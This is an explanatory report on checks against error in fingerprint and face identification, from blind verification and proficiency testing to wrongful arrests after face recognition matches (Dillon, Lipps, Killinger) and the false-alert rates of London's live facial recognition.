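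After the Mayfield error, the FBI laboratory gave 16 earlier identifications from database searches to new examiners who did not know the original conclusions, and the Inspector General reported that they confirmed all 16. The result is encouraging but weak evidence, because a laboratory with an error rate as high as 17 per cent would still have a 5 per cent chance of getting all 16 right. The laboratory had chosen cases with digital images of the latent print, although image quality had not caused the Mayfield error. The Inspector General suggested reviewing cases that depended on a single print from a database search, which were more like Mayfield's.

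Blind verification takes longer because the second examiner has to repeat the work without being told where to look. An examiner who doesn't know which finger matched may have to compare all ten instead of one. Laboratories also face more disagreements, many of them over correct identifications from poor prints. A rule that both examiners must agree would therefore reject some true matches as well as false ones.

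As in the Dutch system, a verifier can still guess the answer if examiners send only matches for checking. An FBI review team proposed adding a decoy latent print and known print to the package, and including no match in up to 10 per cent of packages. The Inspector General supported the idea but objected to the plan for only one blind check in each case, because verifiers would know which check might contain a non-match and could take less care with the others. The office preferred to include non-matches in a small share of all verifications, chosen by someone other than the first examiner.

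Known non-matches also let a laboratory measure how well verification works. If a verifier catches only a third of errors, as in the invented example, the laboratory can expect about 20 false confirmations from 30 decoys. In ordinary casework, nobody may discover such errors. But the decoys must be convincing, and one of the Inspector General's consultants worried that laboratories would struggle to find enough close non-matches.

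Stewart and Kukucka's proposal to add known innocents to face candidate lists uses the same principle. Suppose a list contains ten candidates from the search and ten equally similar people who died before the crime. A reviewer who picks at random will choose a dead person half the time, and the agency will know that the choice was wrong. The benefit disappears if the added faces are easy to dismiss, and equally similar faces are hard to find because the search has already picked the closest lookalikes among millions of people. An agency would need a large collection of suitable photographs, and each reviewer would have twice as many faces to check. The proposal has a clear rationale, but Stewart and Kukucka did not test it, so its benefit has not been measured.

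A second examiner's disagreement must also be able to affect the result. The Inspector General warned that a process for resolving conflicts could let one examiner talk the other into agreeing, and suggested starting again with new examiners. In 2011 the FBI still asked the two examiners to discuss their differences before supervisors stepped in. If the examiners then agreed, the report to investigators did not mention the dispute, although new rules required the case file to record it.

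### Blind proficiency tests in casework

Blind proficiency testing checks the whole system instead of a single case. A laboratory's quality staff create a fictional case with a known answer and send it through the normal route, so examiners do not know it is a test. In an open test, examiners may take more care than usual, so the result may not show how they usually perform.

The Houston Forensic Science Center, which is independent of the police, began blind testing in 2015. The program now covers six disciplines, according to *Solving Daubert's Dilemma for the Forensic Sciences Through Blind Testing*. In *Latent print quality in blind proficiency testing*, Gardner, Neuman and Kelley (2021) studied 376 latent prints that the laboratory placed in 144 cases over about two and a half years.

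Since the examiners made no false identifications, a common rule of thumb puts their highest plausible error rate at about 3 divided by the number of prints, or 0.8 per cent. Showing that the rate is below 0.1 per cent would take about 3,000 prints without an error, or roughly 20 years at Houston's pace. Laboratories could reach that number sooner by pooling their results, if their tests were similarly difficult.

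These results cannot show whether blind testing makes examiners more accurate, because they were not compared with results from a laboratory that did not use it. Blind testing is useful for finding weaknesses, including in the search and the verification, before they harm someone. It takes considerable work, since staff have to produce realistic evidence and paperwork in addition to the annual tests that accreditation requires. Few laboratories have introduced such programs and published the results, and CSAFE was still describing calls for wider use in February 2025.

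### Checks on a face match

Many police face searches have no equivalent of the fingerprint verifier. One officer may run the search, choose a candidate and pass the photograph to a detective. The Facial Identification Scientific Working Group (FISWG), which drafts guidance for people who compare faces, recommends more demanding training than many of those officers receive. Its minimum recommendations, in 2019 slides published by NIST, include aptitude tests for both reviewers and examiners, who should also demonstrate competence in comparison techniques and be retested regularly. FISWG recommends the same training for a "technical reviewer", who checks other people's work, but these training recommendations do not oblige an agency to have every match checked.

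Guidance on methods leaves a similar gap. OSAC, a NIST-run body that reviews forensic standards, has a *Standard Guide for Facial Comparison* (2022). ASTM's *New Guide for Facial Comparison*, a similarly titled standards project, covers manual comparison but explicitly excludes operating procedures, documentation requirements and the use of face recognition algorithms. It therefore does not settle whether a reviewer should see the software's ranking, or whether a second reviewer should see the first one's choice.

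Separate standards fill part of the gap. NIST added guides on wording opinions to its register in 2023 and guides on minimum documentation in 2024. In August 2026 it added a new edition of the feature list that examiners use to compare faces part by part. The register is voluntary, so police forces may not follow the guides it lists.

Biometric Update's *Danish forensic procedure addresses subjectivity in face biometrics investigations* describes a fuller check, in which analysts make fully documented, double-blind comparisons using a feature list based on FISWG's guidelines. They give their conclusion as a number from −3 to +3, with 0 meaning inconclusive. A full comparison takes half a day. If two analysts each spent that long on every face, a list of 20 candidates would take them 20 working days in total, so few agencies could use the method for the whole list.

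An agency could start with a quick blind check and reserve the full comparison for the candidate it wants to investigate. In the blind check, the second reviewer would receive the whole candidate list in a new order, without scores or the first reviewer's choice, and could reject every candidate. Sending only the chosen photograph would reveal the first reviewer's answer. The EU's requirement that two people confirm certain face matches could also be undermined if the second person already knows what the first decided.

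## How a lead becomes an arrest without independent evidence

After a detective gets a name from a face search, a photo array is a quick way to seek confirmation. The array can add very little, even though it can look like independent evidence because the witness may know nothing about the search.

### Why witnesses pick the lookalike

Police build an array by surrounding the suspect's photograph with fillers who look like the suspect. Robert Dillon's lawyers explain in the ACLU's amended complaint of July 2026 why this goes wrong after a face search. The search picks out a suspect who resembles the offender, but the fillers are chosen only to resemble the suspect, so they usually look less like the offender than the suspect does. Even an innocent suspect is therefore likely to fit the witness's memory better than anyone else in the array.

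Some invented figures illustrate how much weaker a witness's identification is as evidence when face recognition software found the suspect. Suppose witnesses pick the true offender from an array 60 per cent of the time. If police found the suspect through an anonymous tip, witnesses might pick an innocent suspect 10 per cent of the time. The likelihood ratio is 60 divided by 10, so a pick multiplies the odds of guilt by 6. If the software found the suspect, witnesses might pick an innocent lookalike 50 per cent of the time, so a pick multiplies the odds by only 1.2.

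In the earlier example of a search of 10 million people, a candidate had about a 4.5 per cent chance of being the offender. A ratio of 6 would raise that to 22 per cent, but a ratio of 1.2 raises it only to 5.4 per cent. The array also does little to clear a lookalike. If the witness does not pick the suspect, the odds that the suspect is the offender fall by a fifth, compared with more than half for the suspect from the tip.

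Police could reduce the problem by choosing fillers who look like the offender. Suppose all six faces resembled the offender equally, and witnesses picked one of them half the time when the offender was absent. Each innocent person would then have about an 8 per cent chance of being picked. Similar fillers would also mislead some witnesses when the offender was present, but even if correct picks fell from 60 to 45 per cent, a guilty suspect would still be more than five times as likely to be picked as an innocent one. The main difficulty is finding faces that are similar enough, as it is when adding known innocent people to a candidate list.

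According to the complaint, witnesses picked the wrong person from an array in more than half of the 15 known wrongful arrests in the US. This figure doesn't measure how often lookalikes mislead witnesses in general, because police are less likely to arrest a suspect whom the witness rejects, and those cases rarely enter the count.

A detective's own comparison is usually weaker still, because the detective, unlike the witness, never saw the offender in person.

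### Robert Dillon and the "93% match"

The complaint gives the fullest account of how a photo array can lead from a face search to an arrest. It names the city of Jacksonville Beach, Florida, two officers and the Jacksonville sheriff as defendants. The details below are its allegations, not a court's findings.

Shortly before midnight on 2 November 2023, a man in a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach repeatedly asked a girl under 12 to leave with him. The next morning an officer used a phone to photograph the surveillance footage on a computer screen. The low-resolution pictures showed the man's face at an angle and partly in shadow. Dillon's lawyers believe that these pictures became the probe image, although police could have exported sharper frames from the video.

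The lead investigator, Scott O'Connell, sent the pictures to other agencies. James Walters, a sergeant in the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office, ran a face search and replied on 15 December. In his notes, O'Connell described the result as "a 93% match on facial features" to Dillon. The lawyers allege that Walters did not say how many other people the software had returned or how they had scored, and did not warn that the result was only an investigative lead.

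O'Connell called Dillon that afternoon. Dillon, a commercial crabber, said he lived in Fort Myers, more than 300 miles away, and had never visited Jacksonville Beach. He also described a scar running from his hairline to his nose. Dillon recalls O'Connell saying that he was looking at the mugshot and the video and was convinced they showed the same man.

On 10 January 2024, another officer showed six photographs to the restaurant's manager, who had worked on the night of the incident but had been too busy to follow what the man said to the girl. The manager picked Dillon and wrote that she was "100%" sure. The police never showed the photographs to the girl.

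The manager told O'Connell that the man was a regular customer whom she had seen several times, so she may have known his face better than somebody who had glimpsed him once. But this is hard to reconcile with her identifying Dillon as the offender, because Dillon would have had to make repeated round trips of more than 600 miles to eat at this McDonald's.

O'Connell had also requested licence plate records for Dillon's two vehicles. An analyst found that no reader in the county had recorded either vehicle on the day of the incident or on the days before and after it. This does not prove that Dillon was elsewhere, since he could have travelled in another car or avoided the readers. Suppose that, if Dillon was guilty, there was an 80 per cent chance that he drove his own vehicle and a 60 per cent chance that the readers would record it if he did. The chance of finding no record would then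 be 52 per cent if he was guilty and close to 100 per cent if he was innocent. On these invented figures, the lack of a record roughly halves the odds of guilt, which more than cancels the factor of 1.2 from the array.

The complaint alleges that O'Connell then did nothing more for six months. On 31 July 2024 he applied for a warrant, and a judge signed it the next day. The application cited the 93 per cent figure and said that the manager had picked "the same subject" whom Walters had identified, which made the two results look like separate evidence. It allegedly left out the following facts:

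- The readers had not recorded Dillon's vehicles.
- The manager had called the offender a regular customer, and Dillon lived more than 300 miles away.
- Dillon had denied involvement and described his scar.
- The probe was of poor quality.
- The department's own policy treated face search results strictly as leads.
- The manager had not witnessed the conversation with the girl.

If this account is accurate, O'Connell kept investigating after the software produced a name but gave too little weight to the evidence he found against the match. This is the second of the two failings that Skitka set out to separate. The complaint also lists checks he could have made but didn't. The offender seems to have ordered in advance, probably through an app, so McDonald's may have had an account in his name. If he was a regular customer, older footage might have shown his face more clearly.

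Dillon spent the night in jail after a deputy arrested him at home on 26 August 2024. Prosecutors dropped the charges on 24 October, 59 days after the arrest.

The agencies involved have each attributed the decision to others. Jacksonville Beach's police said only that warrant requests go to the State Attorney's Office, which decides whether to proceed. The Jacksonville sheriff, T.K. Waters, said that if an officer offered him a face search hit as probable cause, he would "probably kick you out of my office." The original June version of the ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026) also named the sheriff of Pinellas County, whose office runs Florida's shared face search system. That office responded that O'Connell had been wrong to find probable cause solely from a photograph in the search results, and the amended complaint no longer names its sheriff.

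O'Connell could answer that he did not rely solely on the search, because the manager had picked Dillon with complete confidence. That defence would depend on how much the manager's choice added to the software's match. The department's policy required officers to make their own "identity determination" but, according to the complaint, did not specify what evidence would support one, so an officer could reasonably have thought that an array was enough.

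### Angela Lipps and the photograph on a fake ID

Police arrested Angela Lipps, a grandmother from Elizabethton, Tennessee, without needing a witness. In April and May 2025, a woman used a fake US Army identity card to withdraw tens of thousands of dollars from banks around Fargo, North Dakota. Police in neighbouring West Fargo were investigating a similar fraud. They had their own face search software, Clearview AI, according to Reason's *Fargo Police Refuse To Apologize To Tennessee Grandma* (2026). The software returned a photograph of Lipps from social media.

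Fargo's police chief, Dave Zibolski, explained in MPR News' *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest* that West Fargo's police had used photographs from the fake IDs as the probe, not an image of the woman at the bank. Fargo's detectives received the result and, he said, "assumed wrongly" that West Fargo had searched the surveillance photographs as well.

This mistake would matter even if the search had used a higher threshold or a perfect algorithm. A forger can put anyone's photograph on a card, so the search could at best identify the person in that photograph. To link that person to the fraud, police also had to show that the same face appeared in the bank's video.

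A Fargo detective compared the video with Lipps's social media and driving licence photographs. He wrote that she appeared to be the suspect because of her facial features, body type, hairstyle and hair colour, according to WDAY News. Lipps said that nobody from the department called to question her. Her lawyers dispute the resemblance, alleging that her build, facial features and tattoos differ from those of the woman in the video, according to ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026).

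West Fargo's detectives had the same lead but decided they did not have enough evidence to charge anybody in their own case, and they sent no charges against Lipps to the prosecutor.

Zibolski at first defended the arrest by pointing out that a prosecutor had reviewed the investigation and a judge had approved the warrant and extradition. *Woman files $10 million lawsuit against City of Fargo and Police detective* (Coen, 2026) quotes that defence and gives the department's timeline. But neither review was likely to catch the central error, because the detectives had misunderstood which image the software searched. Like the second examiner in the Mayfield case, the prosecutor and judge started from somebody else's conclusion.

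US marshals arrested Lipps at gunpoint on 14 July 2025 while she was babysitting, according to TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026). She spent 108 days in jail in Tennessee and another 55 in North Dakota, where she could not pay a $100,000 bond. The face match may not account for all 163 days, because Tennessee authorities were also resolving alleged probation violations from an unrelated earlier case while she was jailed there.

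Fargo police said they first learned on 5 December that she was in custody. Kramer reports in *Attorney discusses potential lawsuit after Tennessee grandmother jailed by facial recognition error* that, according to an email, six Fargo detectives received notice of the arrest in July.

Bank records freed her by showing that she had been in Tennessee at the time of the crimes. No one in the case told the prosecutor about possible evidence of her innocence until her lawyer did on 12 December, when she had been in custody for 151 days. She left jail 12 days later, on Christmas Eve.

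The prosecutor dismissed the charges without prejudice, so the state could bring them again. Police said the new evidence left it unclear whether Lipps had taken part, and in March 2026 they still described the investigation as active. When Zibolski admitted the department's errors that month, he gave that as his reason for not apologising to her. He did apologise for the damage to public trust. He also temporarily barred detectives from using other departments' face searches, and a new written policy followed. He said police had arrested another person over the fraud.

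In September 2026 Lipps sued the city and the detective, Lucas Heck, for $10 million. She alleges false arrest and malicious prosecution, and says the department failed to train and supervise officers who used face search results. She does not accuse Heck of running the search himself. The city denies all the allegations and has asked a federal judge to dismiss the case with prejudice, so that she could not file it again, according to Electric 94.9's *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident’s $10 million suit* (2026).

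### What a wrongful arrest costs

An arrest can harm a person long after a night in jail. Dillon's complaint says that he paid $1,500 and pledged the title to his truck for bail, then paid a lawyer several thousand dollars. He could not work for about a month and fell behind on his rent. His mugshot stayed on a county website until a television reporter intervened, and it took almost a year to clear the arrest from his record. Because of the charge, he now avoids talking to children he meets in public. His lawyers believe that his photographs remain in the gallery, so future searches could return him again.

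Lipps says she lost her home, her car and other belongings while in jail. Her lawsuit also alleges that the jails denied her medication and dentures, and that she still has panic attacks and fears for her liberty. One of her lawyers said they asked for a specific statement that she had no part in the fraud and never received one (Ratanpal, 2026, *Tennessee woman sues Fargo, city detective over AI-aided arrest*).

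In March 2026 the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office had Jalil Richardson arrested for stealing a car. When the car was stolen, he was at work 400 miles away in Charlotte, North Carolina, where he lived. The ACLU alleges that the office described his photograph as an "85% match" and then did nothing more than show the victim a photo array. He spent nearly three months in jail and lost his job, his home and custody of two of his children before prosecutors dropped the charges.

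The length of these detentions depended more on bail and transfers between states than on the strength of the evidence. Dillon could raise bail, but Lipps could not. Lipps and Richardson also had to wait to be transferred to another state. A search that extends far beyond the local area, as Clearview's does, makes such transfers more likely because it can return someone with no connection to the place where the crime happened. Distance also makes the error easier to expose, if someone checks where the suspect was at the time.

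### Known cases

The table covers ten arrests. Its details come mainly from lawsuits and news coverage, so many remain allegations. The last column lists evidence that police had or could have looked for before the arrest.

| Person, police and year of arrest | Time held | What seemed to confirm the match | What pointed to an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nijeer Parks, New Jersey, 2019 | 10 days | An officer's comparison | He was miles away |
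| Michael Oliver, Detroit, 2019 | 3 days | Photo array | Tattoos that the offender lacked |
| Robert Williams, Detroit, 2020 | About 30 hours | Photo array | A video he had posted from elsewhere |
| Randal Reid, Louisiana, 2022 | 6 days | Nothing the ACLU describes | He had never been to Louisiana |
| Porcha Woodruff, Detroit, 2023 | About 11 hours | Photo array | She was visibly pregnant |
| Robert Dillon, Florida, 2024 | Overnight | Photo array | Distance, scar, licence plate search |
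| Alain Osorio, Kentucky, 2024 | Not reported | Nothing, he alleges | He was not at the bank |
| Trevis Williams, New York, 2025 | Over 2 days | Photo array | Phone location and height |
| Angela Lipps, North Dakota, 2025 | 163 days | A detective's comparison | Bank records |
| Jalil Richardson, Florida, 2026 | Nearly 3 months | Photo array | He was at work in another state |

In most rows, the evidence in the last column concerns where the person was, and police could have looked for it without comparing faces. But the tattoos and the pregnancy were visible differences, so a careful comparison of the whole person might have caught those errors without any outside records.

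The count of 15 appears in the ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026), which lists ten states where police have made such arrests. The amended complaint names 14 people. They include every person in the table except Osorio, along with these five:

- Kimberlee Williams, whom police arrested in 2021 at the request of police in Maryland.
- Christopher Gatlin, in St Louis in 2021.
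- Alonzo Sawyer, in Maryland in 2022.
- Javier Lorenzano-Nunez, in Phoenix in 2024.
- Beau Burgess, in Orlando in 2025.

The fifteenth is probably Jason Killinger, because the ACLU's list of states includes Nevada and none of the 14 cases happened there. Burt (2026) reports in *Civil liberties groups join lawsuit over Reno PD reliance* that Reno police arrested Killinger after a casino's face recognition system matched him.

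Osorio's arrest brings the total to at least 16, because Kentucky is not among the ten states. Prosecutors dropped a check fraud charge after he showed that he had not been at the bank, and a federal judge has let his lawsuit proceed, according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). An arrest in Minnesota may add another, because that state is not on the list either and a lawsuit over the arrest names as defendants the county staff who operated face recognition software (ACLU of Minnesota, 2023).

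Minor (2026), in *Fort Myers man sues Jax Beach police, JSO*, reports that Dillon's lawyers count more than two dozen wrongful arrests since 2019, but they give the number as 15 in their complaint. The news report doesn't explain the difference. The larger figure may use a looser definition. Even the smaller figure includes different kinds of errors. In Lipps's case, the software may have correctly matched the photograph on the fake ID, and in Killinger's, a casino rather than the police ran the search.

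Such arrests also happen outside the US. In 2023 Russian police arrested Alexander Tsvetkov, a scientist, after software reported a 55 per cent resemblance between him and a sketch of a suspect in murders committed about 20 years earlier. He spent around ten months in detention, although colleagues said he had been on a research expedition at the time of the killings. The case followed the same pattern as the American ones, but the probe was even weaker because a sketch records a witness's memory of a face.

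### Why the true number is unknown

The known cases come from lawsuits and journalism, which can take years to reveal an arrest. The complaint gives the months of arrest and first public report for 13 people, and the median delay between them was eight months. Gatlin's case took more than three years to become public, and Kimberlee Williams's took almost five. Some arrests from 2025 and 2026 have therefore probably not been reported yet, so a rise or fall in the recent count is weak evidence of whether police are becoming more careful.

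The people on the list also tend to have unusually good proof of innocence. Lipps and Richardson were in other states, and Reid had never visited the state that issued his warrant. An innocent person who lives near the crime scene and was home alone that evening has no such proof. That person may plead guilty to get out of jail, or a jury may convict based on the witness's choice, and in either case nobody would list the arrest as wrongful.

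Jacksonville police arrested Willie Lynch in 2015 over a $50 sale of crack cocaine after running a poor photograph through Florida's face recognition system. The software gave the match a low score, but an analyst sent officers Lynch's photograph and criminal history and said he was the likely offender. Detectives later conceded that they had not received the other candidates' photographs. Lynch maintained that the match was false. Without those photographs or an alibi as strong as Lipps's, an outsider cannot tell whether he belongs on the list, and he does not appear to be among the ACLU's 15.

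Some defendants may also never learn that a face search led police to them. If the police report mentions only that a witness picked the suspect from an array, the case looks like an ordinary mistaken identification.

### The police case for face search

Police often have a clear image of an offender but no name. Without face search, they can circulate the image and hope somebody recognises the person, which may take weeks and produce its own mistakes. A search takes minutes and may supply the first useful lead in the case. British forces made a similar argument when a stricter threshold cut the share of searches that returned a possible match.

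New York's police reported that in 2019 they received 9,850 requests for face searches and found 2,510 possible matches, about one for every four requests. These included matches in 68 murders, 66 rapes and 386 robberies, all of them only possible matches. If even a tenth of the murder leads had identified a killer whom detectives would otherwise have missed, the benefit would have been substantial.

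However, the figures count possible matches rather than solved cases. Some of the people matched must have been innocent lookalikes, and detectives would have identified some of the guilty anyway through witnesses or fingerprints. To measure the benefit, a force would need to record how many leads ended in a conviction supported by independent evidence, and compare the results with similar cases where it did not use face search.

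Supporters can also point out that known errors are rare. Florida's police were running about 8,000 searches a month in 2016. At that rate they would have run almost a million in the following decade, and the ACLU lists three wrongful arrests by police in the state. But most searches never lead to an arrest, so it would be more relevant to know what share of the arrests that followed a search were wrong, and nobody can calculate that from these counts.

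If 1 per cent of New York's 2,510 possible matches in a single year had led to a wrongful arrest, there would have been about 25 that year. The ACLU's list contains one New York case for all years. Either the true rate is far below 1 per cent, or most wrongful arrests remain hidden, or both, and the evidence does not show which.

Defenders of the technology also argue that investigators cause these arrests, not the software. Ann Liebschutz, a government affairs specialist whom Minor interviewed, said that proper care in seeking a warrant "can eliminate any of these challenges". The main cases partly support that view, since West Fargo's detectives declined to charge anybody on the same lead that Fargo's detectives used to get a warrant. But care can't eliminate the problem, because some innocent suspects have no records to clear them, and the experiments on face comparison suggest that people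 often fail to notice when software has matched the wrong person.

Police get most of the benefit of a search when it gives them a name to investigate, while the worst harm follows the arrest. Checking bank or work records before an arrest would usually delay the arrest of a guilty suspect by days or weeks. In an urgent case, that delay could let a dangerous person escape or attack someone else, but the frauds Fargo's detectives were investigating were already more than a month old when they sent the file to the prosecutor. In Dillon's case, according to the complaint, more than seven months passed between the search result and the warrant application.

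## When officers act on a match on the spot

The detectives in the Dillon and Lipps cases had weeks or months to check a match before an arrest. An officer who receives a match while the person is standing there may have only minutes, with no trained examiner to compare the faces and nobody to check the result. But some checks are easier in person, such as looking for scars and tattoos, asking questions and inspecting documents. These can expose a wrong match if the officer gives them enough weight.

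### Mobile Fortify and the birth certificate

US immigration agents use a phone app called Mobile Fortify to identify people they stop. The agent photographs the person's face, and the app sends the picture to a matching service at Customs and Border Protection (CBP). If the service finds no match, the agent can use the phone to capture the person's fingerprints and search with those instead, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE launches new facial recognition app to identify people*, which summarises a February 2025 government privacy analysis.

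After a match, the agent sees the matched person's name, date of birth, nationality and immigration file number, and whether a judge has ordered their deportation. 404 Media's *Inside ICE's Supercharged Facial Recognition App of 200 Million Images* bases this description on Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) user manuals. With 200 million images to search, even a false match rate of 1 in 100 million would produce two wrong matches per search on average. Seeing a deportation order could also create contextual bias by making a doubtful match more convincing, as the supposed criminal record did in Stewart and Kukucka's experiment.

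In remarks quoted by Common Dreams, Representative Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, said ICE officials had told the committee that a match is a "definitive" determination of a person's status. He said an officer may ignore evidence of citizenship, including a birth certificate, if the app identifies the person as an alien. Stanley, a policy analyst at the ACLU, contrasts this with the widespread caution about face matches in American policing. The Justice Department, for example, tells police to treat a match only as a lead.

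A birth certificate can reveal an error about citizenship even when the app has found the right person. A face match can at best show whose record the agent is looking at, and that record may be wrong or out of date. Just Futures Law (2026), a legal advocacy group, warns that the databases behind the app may contain inaccurate data. ICE could reasonably argue that a birth certificate is weak proof of identity, since it has no photograph and somebody could borrow or forge one, but that is a reason to check the certificate rather than ignore it.

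The app also misidentified a detained woman in Oregon in 2025, returning a different wrong name in each of two searches, according to a CBP official's testimony reported in 404 Media's *ICE’s Facial Recognition App Misidentified a Woman. Twice*. Because the names conflicted, the agents could tell that at least one was wrong. They would have had no such warning if they had searched only once and treated the result as definitive. This single case does not show how often the app makes this mistake.

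Gurmu, Opoti and Mohamed (2026) report in *Black Migrants Bear Brunt of ICE's Facial Recognition Push* that agents used the app during an immigration operation in Minnesota in early 2026. The city of Minneapolis estimates that the operation led to 4,000 arrests, but that figure does not show how many followed a face match. ICE also plans to offer local police an app that checks immigration status from a face. Cox (2026) reports in *ICE's Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces* that more than a thousand agencies could receive it, and Anderson (2026) reports in *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app* that some already have access. Officers whose departments treat a face match as a lead could then use a tool whose results ICE treats as conclusive.

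### A casino's "100% match" in Reno

In September 2023, the face recognition system at the Peppermill casino in Reno, Nevada, matched Jason Killinger, a long-haul truck driver, to a man the casino had banned for sleeping on the premises. Richard Jager, a Reno police officer, arrested Killinger. Killinger reportedly had identification, but Jager gave more weight to the casino's match.

A body camera recorded part of Jager's reasoning, according to Our Town Reno's *City of Reno Now Faces Possible Liability*. He told Killinger, who was already in handcuffs, that the software had reported a 100 per cent match. He accepted that Killinger might have a double but said the two men were "strikingly similar". The software had picked Killinger because of that resemblance, so an identity document would have been better evidence.

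Some invented figures show how much an identity document should matter. Suppose the casino's matches are right 99 times in 100, so the odds are 99 to 1 that the man is the banned customer. He then produces a driving licence in another name, and it passes the usual checks. If 95 per cent of innocent customers could do this but only 1 in 200 banned customers could, an innocent customer is 190 times as likely as a banned one to produce such a licence. The odds that the man is the banned customer fall to about 1 to 2, so the match is more likely to be wrong than right.

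Jager said in a deposition that Reno police customarily accepted face matches from reputable businesses as identification, according to Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police*. A business's reputation is a poor guide to the quality of its photographs or its match threshold. Jager has since had training in face recognition and said he would not make the same decision again.

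A Reno detective later concluded that Jager had wrongly jailed Killinger. She testified that her supervisor ordered her not to write a report about it, according to local coverage in the AI Incident Database. If her account is correct, the department lost a chance to warn other officers about relying on a casino's match.

The casino settled with Killinger. Federal judge Miranda Du found that Jager had qualified immunity, which protects officials from damages unless they violated clearly established law. But she let Killinger add the city as a defendant over its training. The city's liability now depends mainly on that training, according to Burt (2026), in *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training*.

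### Live face recognition in London

London's Metropolitan Police (the Met) point cameras at a street and compare every passing face with a watchlist of people they are looking for. In 2026 the watchlists have usually held 17,000 to 19,000 people. If a face scores above the threshold, the system sends officers an alert with the two images, and they decide whether to stop the person. Otherwise, it deletes the biometric data immediately, according to the High Court's judgment on the Met's policy, *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* (Holgate and Farbey, 2026).

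One of the claimants, Shaun Thompson, is a Black Londoner who volunteers with a group that works to protect young people from violence. Police stopped him near London Bridge station on 23 February 2024 after the system matched him to his brother. They were looking for the brother, who was on bail on suspicion of causing Thompson grievous bodily harm.

After a visual check, the officers correctly doubted that Thompson was the man on the watchlist, but they still questioned him and made him prove who he was. When he refused to give his fingerprints, they threatened to arrest him.

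Thompson originally challenged the policy in force when officers stopped him. The Met paid him to settle that part of the case and issued a new policy in September 2024. Thompson and Silkie Carlo, director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, then argued that the new policy gave officers too much freedom to choose where to use the cameras and whom to look for. The High Court rejected their challenge in April 2026.

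The court ruled only on whether the new policy was clear enough to prevent arbitrary decisions. The claimants did not argue that the use of the cameras was disproportionate, and Page (2026) notes in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* that this narrow challenge left significant questions unanswered. The ruling does not establish whether officers treated Thompson lawfully or how they should act when they doubt an alert.

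### Two ways to state a false alert rate

The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) reports a false alert rate of 0.0003 per cent for the year to September 2025, or 10 false alerts from more than 3 million faces scanned. This rate measures how likely someone walking past a camera is to trigger a false alert, but an officer deciding whether to stop somebody needs to know what share of alerts are false.

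*MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026), the Metropolitan Police's log of 295 deployments between 6 January and 16 October, contains the data needed to calculate both rates. The table compares the total with one day in Croydon and with a 2020 deployment at Oxford Circus, described in The Verge Today's *London’s Metropolitan Police scanned 8,600 people’s faces without their consent last week*.

| Deployment | Faces | Alerts | False alerts | False alerts per face | False alerts per alert |
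|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford Circus, 2020 | 8,600 | 8 | 7 | 0.08% | 88% |
| Croydon, 9 January 2026 | 7,720 | 9 | 1 | 0.01% | 11% |
| All deployments in the 2026 log | 4,646,590 | 2,878 | 17 | 0.0004% | 0.6% |

The false-alert rate per alert is the rate per face scanned multiplied by the number of faces scanned for each alert. In 2026 the cameras scanned about 1,600 faces per alert, so the rate per alert was about 1,600 times the rate per face. At Oxford Circus, fewer than one in 1,000 faces scanned triggered a false alert, but nearly every alert was false.

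The Croydon figure is not typical, because only 16 of the 295 deployments had any confirmed false alerts. Across the whole log, the false alert rate was low, at about 1 in 170. The police made 1,496 arrests, or 88 for every false alert.

The true rate may be higher, because the log lists about 50 more alerts as true but unconfirmed. Even if all of them were wrong, the share of false alerts would be only about 2.3 per cent. The log also contains mistakes. For example, it gives the rate for Uxbridge, where there was one false alert among 12,308 faces, as 0.00008 per cent instead of 0.008 per cent.

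The share of alerts that are false also depends on how many wanted people pass the cameras. Suppose the software keeps the 2026 rate of one false alert per 273,000 faces, but the police move the cameras to a place where only one face in 100,000 produces a true alert. A million faces would then produce about 10 true alerts and 3.7 false ones, so about 27 per cent of alerts would be false.

The false alert rate per face is a poor measure of a system's usefulness, as a trial by London's rail police shows. *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) reports that the cameras scanned more than 500,000 faces and produced one false match. That is a lower false alert rate per face than the Met's in 2026, but the trial cost £320,000 and did not lead directly to any arrests.

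A true alert, meaning that the system found the right person, is also not always a reason for an arrest. The person may be on the watchlist only because a court has set conditions on their behaviour. Big Brother Watch's *The Met Police’s use of live facial recognition branded “chilling” by campaigners* objects that most people flagged in the Met's 2025 report were not wanted for arrest. In the 2026 log, about 52 per cent of alerts led to an arrest.

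Eight of the 10 false alerts in the 2025 report involved Black people. The Met said the sample was very small and any imbalance was not statistically significant, according to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. Whether the imbalance is significant depends partly on the ethnic make-up of the watchlist and of the people who walked past the cameras. If half the people scanned were Black, at least eight of 10 false alerts would involve Black people about 5 per cent of the time by chance. If 30 per cent were Black, this would happen less than 0.2 per cent of the time.

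### Whether officers check the match themselves

The Metropolitan Police argue that an alert only prompts an officer to make a check. In *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition*, the force maintains that officers assess every alert and that the technology never replaces their judgement.

The Met's results partly support this. No false alert in the 2025 report led to an arrest. Officers did not stop four of the 10 people involved, and they spoke to each of the other six for less than five minutes. They may have ruled out the four by looking at the images, but if so, they still needed to talk to the other six. The numbers are small, but they fit the experiments in which people often failed to spot the software's mistakes by eye.

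Officers may also find it harder to stay alert for errors as the system improves. If one alert in about 170 is false, an officer could work at many deployments without seeing a false one, and trusting the system would nearly always be right. Mismatches were also rare in Mueller and colleagues' experiment, and people who saw only the software's label made more errors on them.

The Reno arrest is harder to reconcile with the police argument. Jager compared the faces and considered that Killinger might have a double, but this did not prevent the arrest. In Thompson's case, the officers' doubts did not end the stop. ICE's reported position on birth certificates goes further by letting agents disregard evidence that could show the match is wrong. An officer's check protects people only if the officer is willing to let them go when other evidence outweighs the match.

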